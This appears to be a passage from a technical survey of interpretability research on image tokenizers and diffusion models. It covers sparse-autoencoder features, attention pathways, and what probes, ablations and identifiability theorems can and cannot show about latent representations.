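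A small classifier trained on the same activations gives firmer evidence for the breeds. It identified the breed correctly in 70.0% of photographs from the bottleneck and 88.6% from the second decoder block. The classifier also did best on the second decoder block for Caltech-101, though by a smaller margin. The bottleneck may therefore have purer features for broad categories, but it doesn't contain more usable information about them than the decoder block does.

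The purity of the features also depends on the amount of noise. On a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, features for breeds were purest at step 25 and those for broad categories at step 200. By step 500, the value for Caltech-101 had doubled from 8.17 to 16.65. These figures show what the network can recognise in a noisy photograph. Generation doesn't start from a photograph, so they don't establish when the content of a generated picture becomes fixed.

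### Separate "what" and "where" information

Category and position can also separate within a single layer. In an attention layer, each location's query and the other locations' keys determine where it takes information from, and their values determine what it receives. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2024), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways*, tested whether these vectors hold different things in Stable Diffusion. Their work predates most of the SAE studies and uses spectral clustering, which groups points by their similarities:

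1. They added noise to photographs, ran the model, and recorded the queries, keys and values in seven attention layers.
2. They built a table A of similarities between locations, both within a photograph and between photographs. One version compared values with values, and the other compared queries with keys.
3. They gave every location a short vector, a row of X, and adjusted these vectors to maximise the average of XᵀD⁻¹AX over the layers, with XᵀX = I. D⁻¹ divides each row of A by its sum. Locations with high similarity end up with similar vectors, and the condition on X stops all of them from becoming the same.
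4. K-means sorted the locations into as many groups as the photographs had labelled categories, and the researchers matched groups to categories.

The table gives the mean IoU in percent. In the last column, objects of the same category count as separate classes if one is on the left and the other on the right, so a method has to separate position as well as category.

| Source of the groups | COCO-Stuff, 27 categories | Cityscapes, 27 categories | Categories split by side |
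|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 25.4 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| Queries and keys | 12.4 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| STEGO | 27.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

A diffusion model's attention values separated categories almost as well as STEGO, a method designed to segment pictures without labels using features from DINO. The diffusion model had not been trained to do this. Its queries and keys did much worse on categories but better on position. A linear model also predicted a location's coordinates more accurately from the groups' underlying vectors when these came from queries and keys, with an error of 19.5 compared with 43.1 for values.

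The separation is partial. When matching allowed only one group per category, the scores on Cityscapes fell to 11.4 for values and 9.7 for queries and keys, so the difference almost disappeared. On COCO-Stuff the difference remained large, at 23.2 and 10.9. The comparison also changes two things at once, because one version compares vectors of the same kind and the other compares queries with keys. Comparing keys with keys would help isolate the effect.

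Zhang and colleagues did not change any of these vectors during generation, so the result is a correlation. It also concerns categories more than objects, since the values group people with people and vehicles with vehicles across the whole collection. If the finding holds, each category has roughly its own region in the space of value vectors, which carry the "what" information. That would be a stronger form of organisation than a direction, although the mean IoU of 25.4% shows that the groups only partly overlap with the categories.

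### When layout and style form

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, which doesn't show how features develop over a longer process. Tinaz and colleagues therefore studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps, using separate SAEs for the start, middle and end.

They first gave the features names. They generated pictures from 40,000 captions, let other networks outline and label the objects, and attached a label to a feature if its map and the object's outline had an IoU above 0.5. With this dictionary, they could predict where an object would appear before the picture existed:

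1. Stop at the chosen step and find the most active features at each location.
2. Look up their labels and average the labels' word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.
3. Compare this average with the word vector for a noun in the prompt, such as "church".
4. Mark the location as "church" if the two are similar enough.

Masks predicted from features in the U-Net's middle block at the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. At that step, the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The masks' accuracy rose until about the middle of generation and then levelled off.

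As with attention maps, this score needs a baseline, because large or central objects raise the IoU by themselves. The baseline could use masks from a second picture generated from the same prompt but different starting noise. Without this baseline, the first-step masks suggest that a layout forms early but don't measure how much of it is already fixed.

The researchers also tried to change the layout. They chose an object and a quadrant of the frame, then added the object's features inside that quadrant and subtracted them elsewhere, always in the middle block. A segmentation network located the object in the finished picture, and they counted the edit as a success if the object's centre lay in the chosen quadrant. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a book and a banana.

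To change the style of 1,000 pictures, they added one feature, such as "cartoon", across the whole frame. The table shows the average change in CLIP similarity to the intended style and the LPIPS distance from the unedited picture.

| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quadrant | Change in similarity to the style | Distance from the unedited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
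| Middle | 35% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

Layout edits worked early and had little or no effect later, judged against a chance level of 25% for the quadrants. Style edits worked best in the middle. Early ones changed the picture's composition without giving it the intended style, and late ones altered only fine texture.

These layout results depend partly on the settings. The edit strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, which gave the early edits an advantage. Much stronger edits might not have helped in the middle stage, where even a strength of 400 caused visible distortions. The scoring may also miss partial successes. In one middle-stage edit, the "book" features turned a teacup in the chosen quadrant into a book but did not move the large original book.

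The result for style is more robust, because Tinaz and colleagues varied the strength of the cartoon edit over a wide range at each stage and saw the same pattern. It is still uncertain because each stage has its own SAE, so they had to look for a matching feature in each. If the early SAE has no good cartoon feature, adding the nearest one would fail even if the model could still change the image's style at that stage.

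The features become more specific as the picture develops. In one picture of a church, the mask at the end of generation left out the doors and windows, presumably because more specific features were active there instead. Across the dictionary, each feature's labels became more alike, and the features became more distinct from one another.

In SDXL Turbo, a similar order appears across blocks within a single step. Composition comes early in the U-Net, in down.2.1, and style comes late, in up.0.1. But Tinaz and colleagues could read the layout from all three blocks they studied, so a block with a strong effect on composition need not be the only one whose activations reveal it.

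### Features in diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer doesn't narrow in the middle as an hourglass does, so there is no obvious layer to search for broad categories. In the transformer DiT, Kim and colleagues found the purest breed features in block 14, near the middle, which scored 9.05 (lower is purer), compared with 10.18 in block 6 and 9.84 in block 22. The classifier also reached 88.6% in block 14, the same as in the best layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, DiT's activations were less sharply localised.

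In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) built an SAE that works at every denoising step of another transformer, PixArt. Before encoding the activations, the SAE adjusts them according to the step t, x′ = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t), which lowered the reconstruction error on new pictures from 0.0123 to 0.0102. Some of its features respond to an eagle's beak, and others to depth, such as "near" and "far". They found these features by collecting 1,000 pictures that contained the target and looking for what the pictures had in common. This shows that a feature responds to beaks, but showing that it is specific to beaks would also require checking how often it responds to other things.

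### Object identity in template tokens

Many recent image transformers use a language model built for chat to encode the prompt. These language models expect the prompt in a fixed template that marks the start and end of each turn. Qwen-Image passes the prompt to its image transformer along with the five template tokens that come after it. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so one would expect them to matter little.

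Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that 76% of the attention from the image to the text went to the five template tokens when the prompts were the short ones of GenEval, a test of whether pictures show the requested objects. With much longer prompts, the template tokens' share fell to 29%, but each still received about seven times as much attention as a word of the prompt.

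A token can receive heavy attention without holding information. The "register" vectors added to CODA, for example, absorb attention that has no useful target. Li and colleagues first tested what the template tokens contain when they enter the transformer by replacing them with their average over 100 prompts. Most pictures hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, though a few lost or changed their object. The template tokens therefore hold very little information about the prompt on entry.

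Li and colleagues then tested whether the template tokens pick up the object's identity inside the transformer. They used a faster version of the model, a single denoising step, and the prompt "An apple". The apple still appeared when they prevented the template tokens from attending to the prompt, but it disappeared once they blocked the tokens' attention to the image in both of the first two layers. They infer that the prompt's meaning enters the image vectors in the first layer, moves from there to the template tokens in the second, and returns to the image vectors in later layers.

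The second experiment used two runs, one for an apple and one for a banana. The transformer has 1,440 attention heads, each of which computes its own queries, keys and values. Li and colleagues copied these from the banana run into the apple run, a few heads at a time, in two different orders:

- Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the picture didn't become a banana and drifted towards the portrait that the model draws without a prompt.
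- Starting with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the heads.

The heads that attend to the prompt therefore don't determine the object. But this doesn't show that the template tokens determine it, because copying a head also copies its queries, keys and values for the image. A head that doesn't attend to the prompt may attend to the template tokens or only to other parts of the image.

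To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of the template tokens alone, for all heads. The apple soon broke down, but a banana never appeared, even when they copied every layer. Copying only the prompt's tokens didn't produce a banana either. The template tokens are therefore necessary for a normal picture, but they can't carry the object's identity by themselves. The researchers conclude that the image vectors hold part of it.

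This also weakens the first experiment. Cutting the template tokens off from the image may erase the apple because the tokens no longer hold "apple", or because their values are now unusual and disrupt every later layer. Replacing those values with ones from a run with the same prompt but different noise would distinguish the two explanations, since the new values would be normal and still belong to an apple.

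The timing also leaves some doubt about the template tokens' role. Copying the relevant heads in the first ten layers was enough to turn the apple into a banana, while copying those in the middle forty changed almost nothing. But in the full model, the image's attention to each template token is near zero in the first layer and reaches half its later level only around layer 11. The object thus seems to be determined before this attention becomes strong, so the template tokens may do more to maintain its identity than to establish it.

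Li and colleagues call the heads that read the prompt "causally inert". They tested this by removing heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps.

| Heads removed | Number | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.1% |
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 288 | 75.5% |
| Those that attend most to the template tokens | 288 | 69.6% |
| Random | 288 | 51.3% |

The model can do without most prompt reading after the early steps. But "inert" is too strong a word for these heads, because removing 360 of them lowered a score that predicts how much people would like the pictures from 9.56 to 8.76. The first layer also has to read the prompt for its meaning to enter the image. Removing heads at random did far more damage than removing the heads that attend to the template tokens, so other heads must matter more for drawing the object. These are probably the heads that connect different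 parts of the image, since removing even a few of them broke the picture into incoherent patches.

The attention pattern and the result of the head swap appeared in two other transformers, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, as well as in Qwen-Image. Each model uses the same template tokens for every prompt. If these tokens do hold the object's identity, they hold an apple for one picture and a banana for the next, as a slot does, and are not dedicated to either.

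## What can one infer about a model's representations from a latent vector that looks consistent?

Suppose a researcher finds that one token of an image tokenizer takes one range of values for dogs and another for cats, in thousands of pictures. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents dogs and cats as different kinds of thing. Schaerf makes an inference of this type about directions in the latent space. If we can isolate a direction for a feature, she writes, "the model has learnt its distinctiveness". To get from the observation to a general claim about image generators, one needs four premises:

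1. The vector's values vary with the category.
2. The model uses those values to draw the category.
3. The category is the model's own way of dividing images, and did not come from the observer or from another network.
4. Other models of the same kind divide images in the same way.

Shuffled labels, new test pictures and objects in unusual surroundings can test whether the values really vary with the category. The other three premises need different evidence, because any of them can be false even when the vector passes these tests.

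### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can read information that the decoder ignores. Suppose a latent vector holds two numbers, one for species and one for everything else, and the decoder multiplies the species number by zero. A probe could identify the species every time, but changing that number would never change the picture. Real models come close to this. Guo and colleagues could remove two Content tokens with hardly any effect on reconstruction, and an image transformer could work without most of its prompt-reading heads late in generation. Naming a feature from the pictures that activate it most carries a similar risk. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that these pictures can look coherent even if the feature has no influence on what the model does.

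To test whether a model uses a latent vector, researchers have to change the vector and look at the result. They can remove it (ablation), give it another value (replacement), or copy its value from one picture into another (transfer). Ablation and transfer can give opposite answers, as two toy decoders show. In both decoders, vectors A and B are 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat.

| The decoder draws a dog if | Set A to 0 in a dog picture | Copy A = 1 into a cat picture |
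|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | Still a dog | Becomes a dog |
| A and B are both 1 | Becomes a cat | Still a cat |

Ablation shows whether the rest of the code is sufficient without the vector. Transfer shows whether the vector's value is enough to bring the property into a picture that lacked it. Replacement shows that the picture depends on the value, but not which property the value encodes. With the second decoder, replacing A changes a dog picture but not a cat picture, so a test on a single picture can overstate or understate how much a decoder uses a vector. The evidence for use is strong when transfer works in many unrelated pictures and copying other vectors doesn't have the same effect.

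Some edits described as removing a concept do more than ablate a feature, which means setting its score to zero. *SAeUron* (2025) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion by multiplying selected SAE features by a negative number. If a feature's score is 5 and the multiplier is −2, the new score is −10, so the edit subtracts three times as much as ablation would. If the concept disappears, we know that pushing against the feature's direction suppresses it, but ablation alone might not have. Steering, which adds a feature, is also limited as evidence. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features can robustly steer a diffusion model's output. This shows that later layers respond to those directions, but without intervention the model may still draw the same content by other means.

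What one can infer also depends on how the examples were chosen. Surkov and colleagues show the first five and last five features of each SAE, which amount to a random sample because the SAE starts from random weights. They also turned on selected features in unrelated prompts, which is a harder test than strengthening them where they are already active. They applied each feature across the whole frame, which they consider a poor fit for the style block because its features usually act locally. One could estimate how many features work by counting how often those in a random sample have the expected effect.

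An intervention can also give the decoder values that training never covered. Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026), in *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*, studied MAETok, a 1D tokenizer with continuous tokens. Given the midpoint between the codes of two photographs, its decoder produces a blurred overlay of both. A version they trained on such mixtures decoded them into natural-looking pictures. Fine-tuning only the decoder in this way also improved the output of generators that already used MAETok's codes. Fine-tuning the decoder can therefore change how well points between codes decode without changing the codes, so a smooth transition from dog to cat is not good evidence about how the encoder arranges dogs and cats.

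### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

An SAE can produce features that look consistent even from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, and on copies with randomized weights. For each feature, another language model wrote a description from examples, then used that description to judge whether marked words in new text had activated the feature.

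For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They failed almost completely only when fresh noise replaced every word in the input. Random networks passed on some of the structure of the text, and the SAEs found it. Trained and random networks differed in how abstract their features were. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few at every depth.

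Something similar could happen with pictures. Grass is already green in the pixels, so an SAE trained on the activations of an untrained U-Net might well have a feature whose map covers lawns. It is much less likely to have a feature for Persian cats of every colour. Training an SAE of the same design on an untrained copy of the diffusion model, using the same photographs, would show which kinds of map don't depend on the diffusion model's training.

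In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK, the design used in the diffusion studies by Surkov and colleagues and by Tinaz and colleagues, recovered 43%. It had the advantage of being set to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real diffusion model.

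They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. In one version, each feature vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting vector. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They also ran an editing test, which copies features from one word to another so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan. The constrained version scored up to 0.78 on this test, and the fully trained one scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

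This baseline is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees, so the new vector can be 0.8r + 0.6w, where r is the random starting vector and w is any learned direction at right angles to it. When the feature vectors were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a feature set can score well on edits without containing the features that the network uses.

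The editing test also trains a mask to select which features to copy, and selecting from tens of thousands of candidates can make up for poor features. RIEBench likewise selects features before transferring them between pictures. An SAE with fixed random directions would be a harder baseline for RIEBench than individual neurons or a block's whole update.

### Many codes for the same pictures

Even a vector that the model demonstrably uses may reflect only one of many equally good ways to encode the same pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem about this two years before Locatello's paper on Slot Attention. It concerns latent numbers z₁ to z_d, with d at least 2, that are statistically independent, so that

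p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

According to the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every number in f(z) depends on every number in z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j). If z stores species and position in separate numbers, each number in f(z) depends on both. With a suitably altered decoder, both codes generate the same pictures equally often, so no method that receives only the pictures can determine which code produced them.

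The simplest case is a rotation by 45 degrees. Let s stand for species, from cat-like to dog-like, and p for position, from left to right. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The rotated code is

u = (s + p)/√2, v = (p − s)/√2

The joint density of s and p depends only on s² + p². Since u² + v² = s² + p², the density of u and v has the same form, so u and v are also independent with variance 1. The decoder can undo the rotation with s = (u − v)/√2 and p = (u + v)/√2 and then proceed as before. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes this as making the rotation the decoder's first operation.

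Changing the species while keeping the position fixed takes (s, p) from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and (u, v) from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41). Both u and v change, so neither is dedicated to species, although the two models generate the same pictures.

For an ordinary autoencoder, the argument is even simpler, because plain reconstruction loss puts no condition on how the codes are distributed. Take any invertible function T of the whole code, including one that mixes tokens, and define a new encoder E′(x) = T(E(x)) and a new decoder D′(z) = D(T⁻¹(z)). Then

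D′(E′(x)) = D(T⁻¹(T(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

The two models produce the same reconstructions, with the same loss and rFID. Their ablation maps would differ, because removing one number from a mixed code affects several properties at once. One model can therefore have a species vector even if the other doesn't. But since both reconstruct the pictures equally well, good reconstructions can't be a reason to think that the pictures naturally divide by species.

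### What can break the symmetry

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of separated codes in practice. Their theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating pictures, but real pictures have structure that a suitable model might exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution. The question is then which parts of a real model favour one code over its equivalents.

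Architecture can do so, because the encoder and decoder must be able to compute T and its inverse. A small convolutional encoder can't mix distant corners of the picture, which is one reason grid latents stay tied to places. A standard VAE also favours certain directions. Suppose the cloud for a picture has a variance of 0.01 in s and 0.25 in p. After the rotation, u and v each have a variance of 0.13, and their covariance is 0.12. The encoder computes a spread for each number but no covariance, so it can't reproduce the rotated cloud, and the loss changes.

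Quantisation rules out many continuous mixtures but leaves others possible. Suppose two tokens each have two possible values.

| Picture | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cat, right | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Dog, left | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Dog, right | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the mixed code, a second token of 1 means "right" for a cat and "left" for a dog. Adding species and position together would have required a third codebook entry. This code doesn't, and the decoder can still recover everything. Training may avoid the mixed code because the decoder has to interpret the second token differently for each species. That tendency would come from the network and its training, so quantisation alone can't guarantee that the tokens have separate roles.

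Extra data can provide a firmer guarantee. Khemakhem and colleagues consider a VAE that also receives an observed variable for each picture, such as a class label. They assume that the latent numbers are independent once this variable is known, that each follows a distribution from a broad family that includes the bell curve, and that different codes decode to different pictures before random noise is added.

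The lighting in our example shows why a label helps. Suppose species has variance 1 and position has variance 4 in dusk pictures, and the reverse at noon. In the rotated code, the covariance of u and v is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 at dusk and −1.5 at noon. These cancel out over all pictures, but u and v are not independent within either group, so the rotated code no longer meets the model's conditions.

If the label changed only the averages of the original numbers, the method might recover only linear mixtures of them. Otherwise, it can often recover the numbers themselves, except for their order and a separate transformation of each. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, had already shown that the extra variable can be a time index or the history of a series, so a video could supply it without human labels. But most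 image tokenizers don't make their latent distribution depend on any such variable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, obtained a guarantee for slots that needs no labels and lets objects depend on one another. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each pixel depends on the latent numbers of at most one object.
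- The pixels of an object do not divide into two groups that carry independent information.
- The model is invertible, and its decoder also lets at most one slot affect each pixel.

Independence here has a precise meaning. If J_S contains the derivatives of the pixels in group S with respect to the latent numbers, two groups S and R are independent when

rank(J_{S∪R}) = rank(J_S) + rank(J_R)

Suppose three latent numbers describe a dog, and each half of its image depends on all three. Each half has rank 3, and so does the whole dog. The whole has a lower rank than the two halves' ranks added together (3 < 3 + 3), so the halves belong to one object. A dog and a cat with three latent numbers each have a combined rank of 6, which equals the sum of their separate ranks, so they count as two objects. A slot with room for three numbers can't hold both animals completely. Some of the information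 would have to go into another slot, and two slots would then affect the same pixels, which violates the assumptions.

These conditions are hard to meet. A patch of lawn in the dog's shadow depends on both the dog and the lawn, and the lighting affects every pixel. Diffusion decoders let every slot influence the whole picture. In tests on images, models that came closer to being invertible and to having each pixel depend on only one slot recovered the true objects better, so the theory is useful even where its conditions hold only roughly. According to *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), such a guarantee covers the kinds of scene seen in training, and extending it to new combinations of objects requires further assumptions.

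Even when the theorem holds, the slots can come in any order, and any invertible change within a slot is possible. We would know that one slot holds the dog, but the dog's species and position could still be mixed together inside that slot, as they are in u and v.

### Where the categories come from

A model can separate categories reliably because another network already separated them. Beißwenger and colleagues describe several current systems that use features from pretrained vision models in training. VA-VAE matches its grid latents to DINOv2's features at each position. REPA trains a diffusion model so that a small network can predict such features from its hidden activations, and GigaTok does the same with activations inside a tokenizer's decoder. InterpTok, Beißwenger and colleagues' own tokenizer, has a loss that pushes two images' codes to be as similar as their DINOv3 features.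 If DINOv3 gives images of dogs similar features, that loss pushes their codes together too.

Schaerf contrasts isolating a direction, which explores what the model itself has learned, with conditioning, which brings in outside knowledge. That contrast is less clear in a text-to-image model, because captions also helped shape its weights during training. An empty prompt removes the text from one run, but the effects of the training captions remain.

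Researchers can also add categories after training. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes SAEmnesia, which trains the SAE with concept labels, and PEAK, which finds features by comparing prompts with and without a target. CLIP labels leave the model unchanged but limit what a researcher can find. If a model separates whole oranges from cut ones, as Kwon and colleagues observed, a test for "orange" alone will miss the distinction.

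Different comparisons are needed for each of these sources:

| Possible source | Comparison | Sign that the structure is borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | Train the same model without the teacher, and again with a different one | The specialisation disappears, or changes to match the new teacher |
| Captions in training | Train on the same pictures without captions | The specialisation disappears |
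| Prompt during generation | Cluster the text embeddings alone | The same groups are already there |
| CLIP as labeller | Use human labels, or form the groups before naming them | The match holds only for CLIP's labels |

Removing a teacher also removes a loss term, which may affect the codes whatever features it uses as its target. A useful third version would therefore keep the term but use an untrained network's features as the target. *COMiT* removed only part of the supervision, which makes its result harder to interpret.

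If a specialisation remains after all of this, learning to reconstruct or generate the training pictures was enough to produce it. The categories could still come partly from the choice of pictures. People collected ImageNet by category, so even a model trained on it without labels learns from pictures selected to show things like dogs, cats and bridges.

### Does the same specialisation recur?

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest test across training runs, training more than 12,000 VAEs with six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. They used simple image datasets whose true properties were known, and measured how well each model separated those properties. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and they attribute the rest to the seed.

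They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. They chose settings that had done well on one image collection and one measure, then applied them to a different collection and measure. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 54.9% of trials, little better than chance. These models had only ten latent numbers and the pictures were far simpler than photographs, so the percentages may not carry over to modern tokenizers. The results still show that a property found in one training run may not appear in other runs of the same method.

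*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports 25 runs of a diffusion model with an image encoder, combining five seeds for the starting weights with five for the choice of noise levels. It found no strong evidence that either seed accounted for how well the model separated properties early in training. Five seeds of each kind could easily miss a moderate effect, so this doesn't contradict the larger study.

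SAEs add their own variation, because two SAEs trained on the same network can find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched features between two such SAEs and found that only some had a close counterpart. Many of the others were still interpretable, so a feature with a clear meaning may not appear in another run. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that accuracy changed smoothly as the penalty on active features changed, with no setting that stood out. This is some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

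Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also do the same thing. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which analyse images and often serve as teachers for tokenizers. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and compared the changes δ and δ′ in the network's output:

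error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which is the error when removing the match has the same effect at half the strength. In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. No pair passed when the second SAE had fixed random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches. This test separates learned features from random ones far more clearly than the scores in the language-model studies did.

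The share of features that passed with all four of the other SAEs was lower, at 8%, 33% and 58% in the three settings. Only the SAE changed between runs, while the network stayed the same, so the test measures how repeatable the SAE's results are. To find out whether a generator would develop the same features again, one would have to retrain it.

One also has to decide which findings about a tokenizer should recur across training runs. If TiTok's blur token is at position 12 in one run and position 5 in the next, it may still be true in general that one position encodes blur, even though the particular position is an accident of the run. The theorems for VAEs and slots also don't determine the order of the latents or slots. One could train several tokenizers, match their positions by their effects on one set of pictures, and test the matches on another set, with shuffled matches as a control.

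Results differ between architectures. Lao Beyer and colleagues found positions that clearly corresponded to particular attributes in the quantised version of TiTok, but not in the continuous one. Schaerf reports that colours people see as similar have similar latent representations in StyleGAN, but not in diffusion models. A model can evidently generate colours well without arranging them by how similar they look to people.

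### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims about a latent vector in order of how much evidence they require, starting with the least. Each claim usually also requires the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the category from the vector | Accuracy on new pictures in which the category appears outside its usual surroundings, and a comparison with shuffled labels |
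| The decoder responds to the vector | Replacement with values that occur in training, tested on many pictures |
| The model uses the vector to draw the category | Transfer between unrelated pictures with a success rate, and ablation that allows for redundancy |
| The vector is dedicated to the category | Little effect on other properties, and no similar effect from other vectors |
| The model learned the category by reconstructing or generating images | Matched training runs without the teacher network or captions |
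| The category is a natural unit for this kind of model | Reasons why training favours this code over equivalent ones, and the same result with new seeds |
| Image generators in general divide pictures this way | The same result across architectures and image collections |

Five tokenizers trained to match DINOv2 may all separate dogs from cats because DINOv2 does. Finding the same category in several models therefore doesn't show where it came from, which has to be tested separately.
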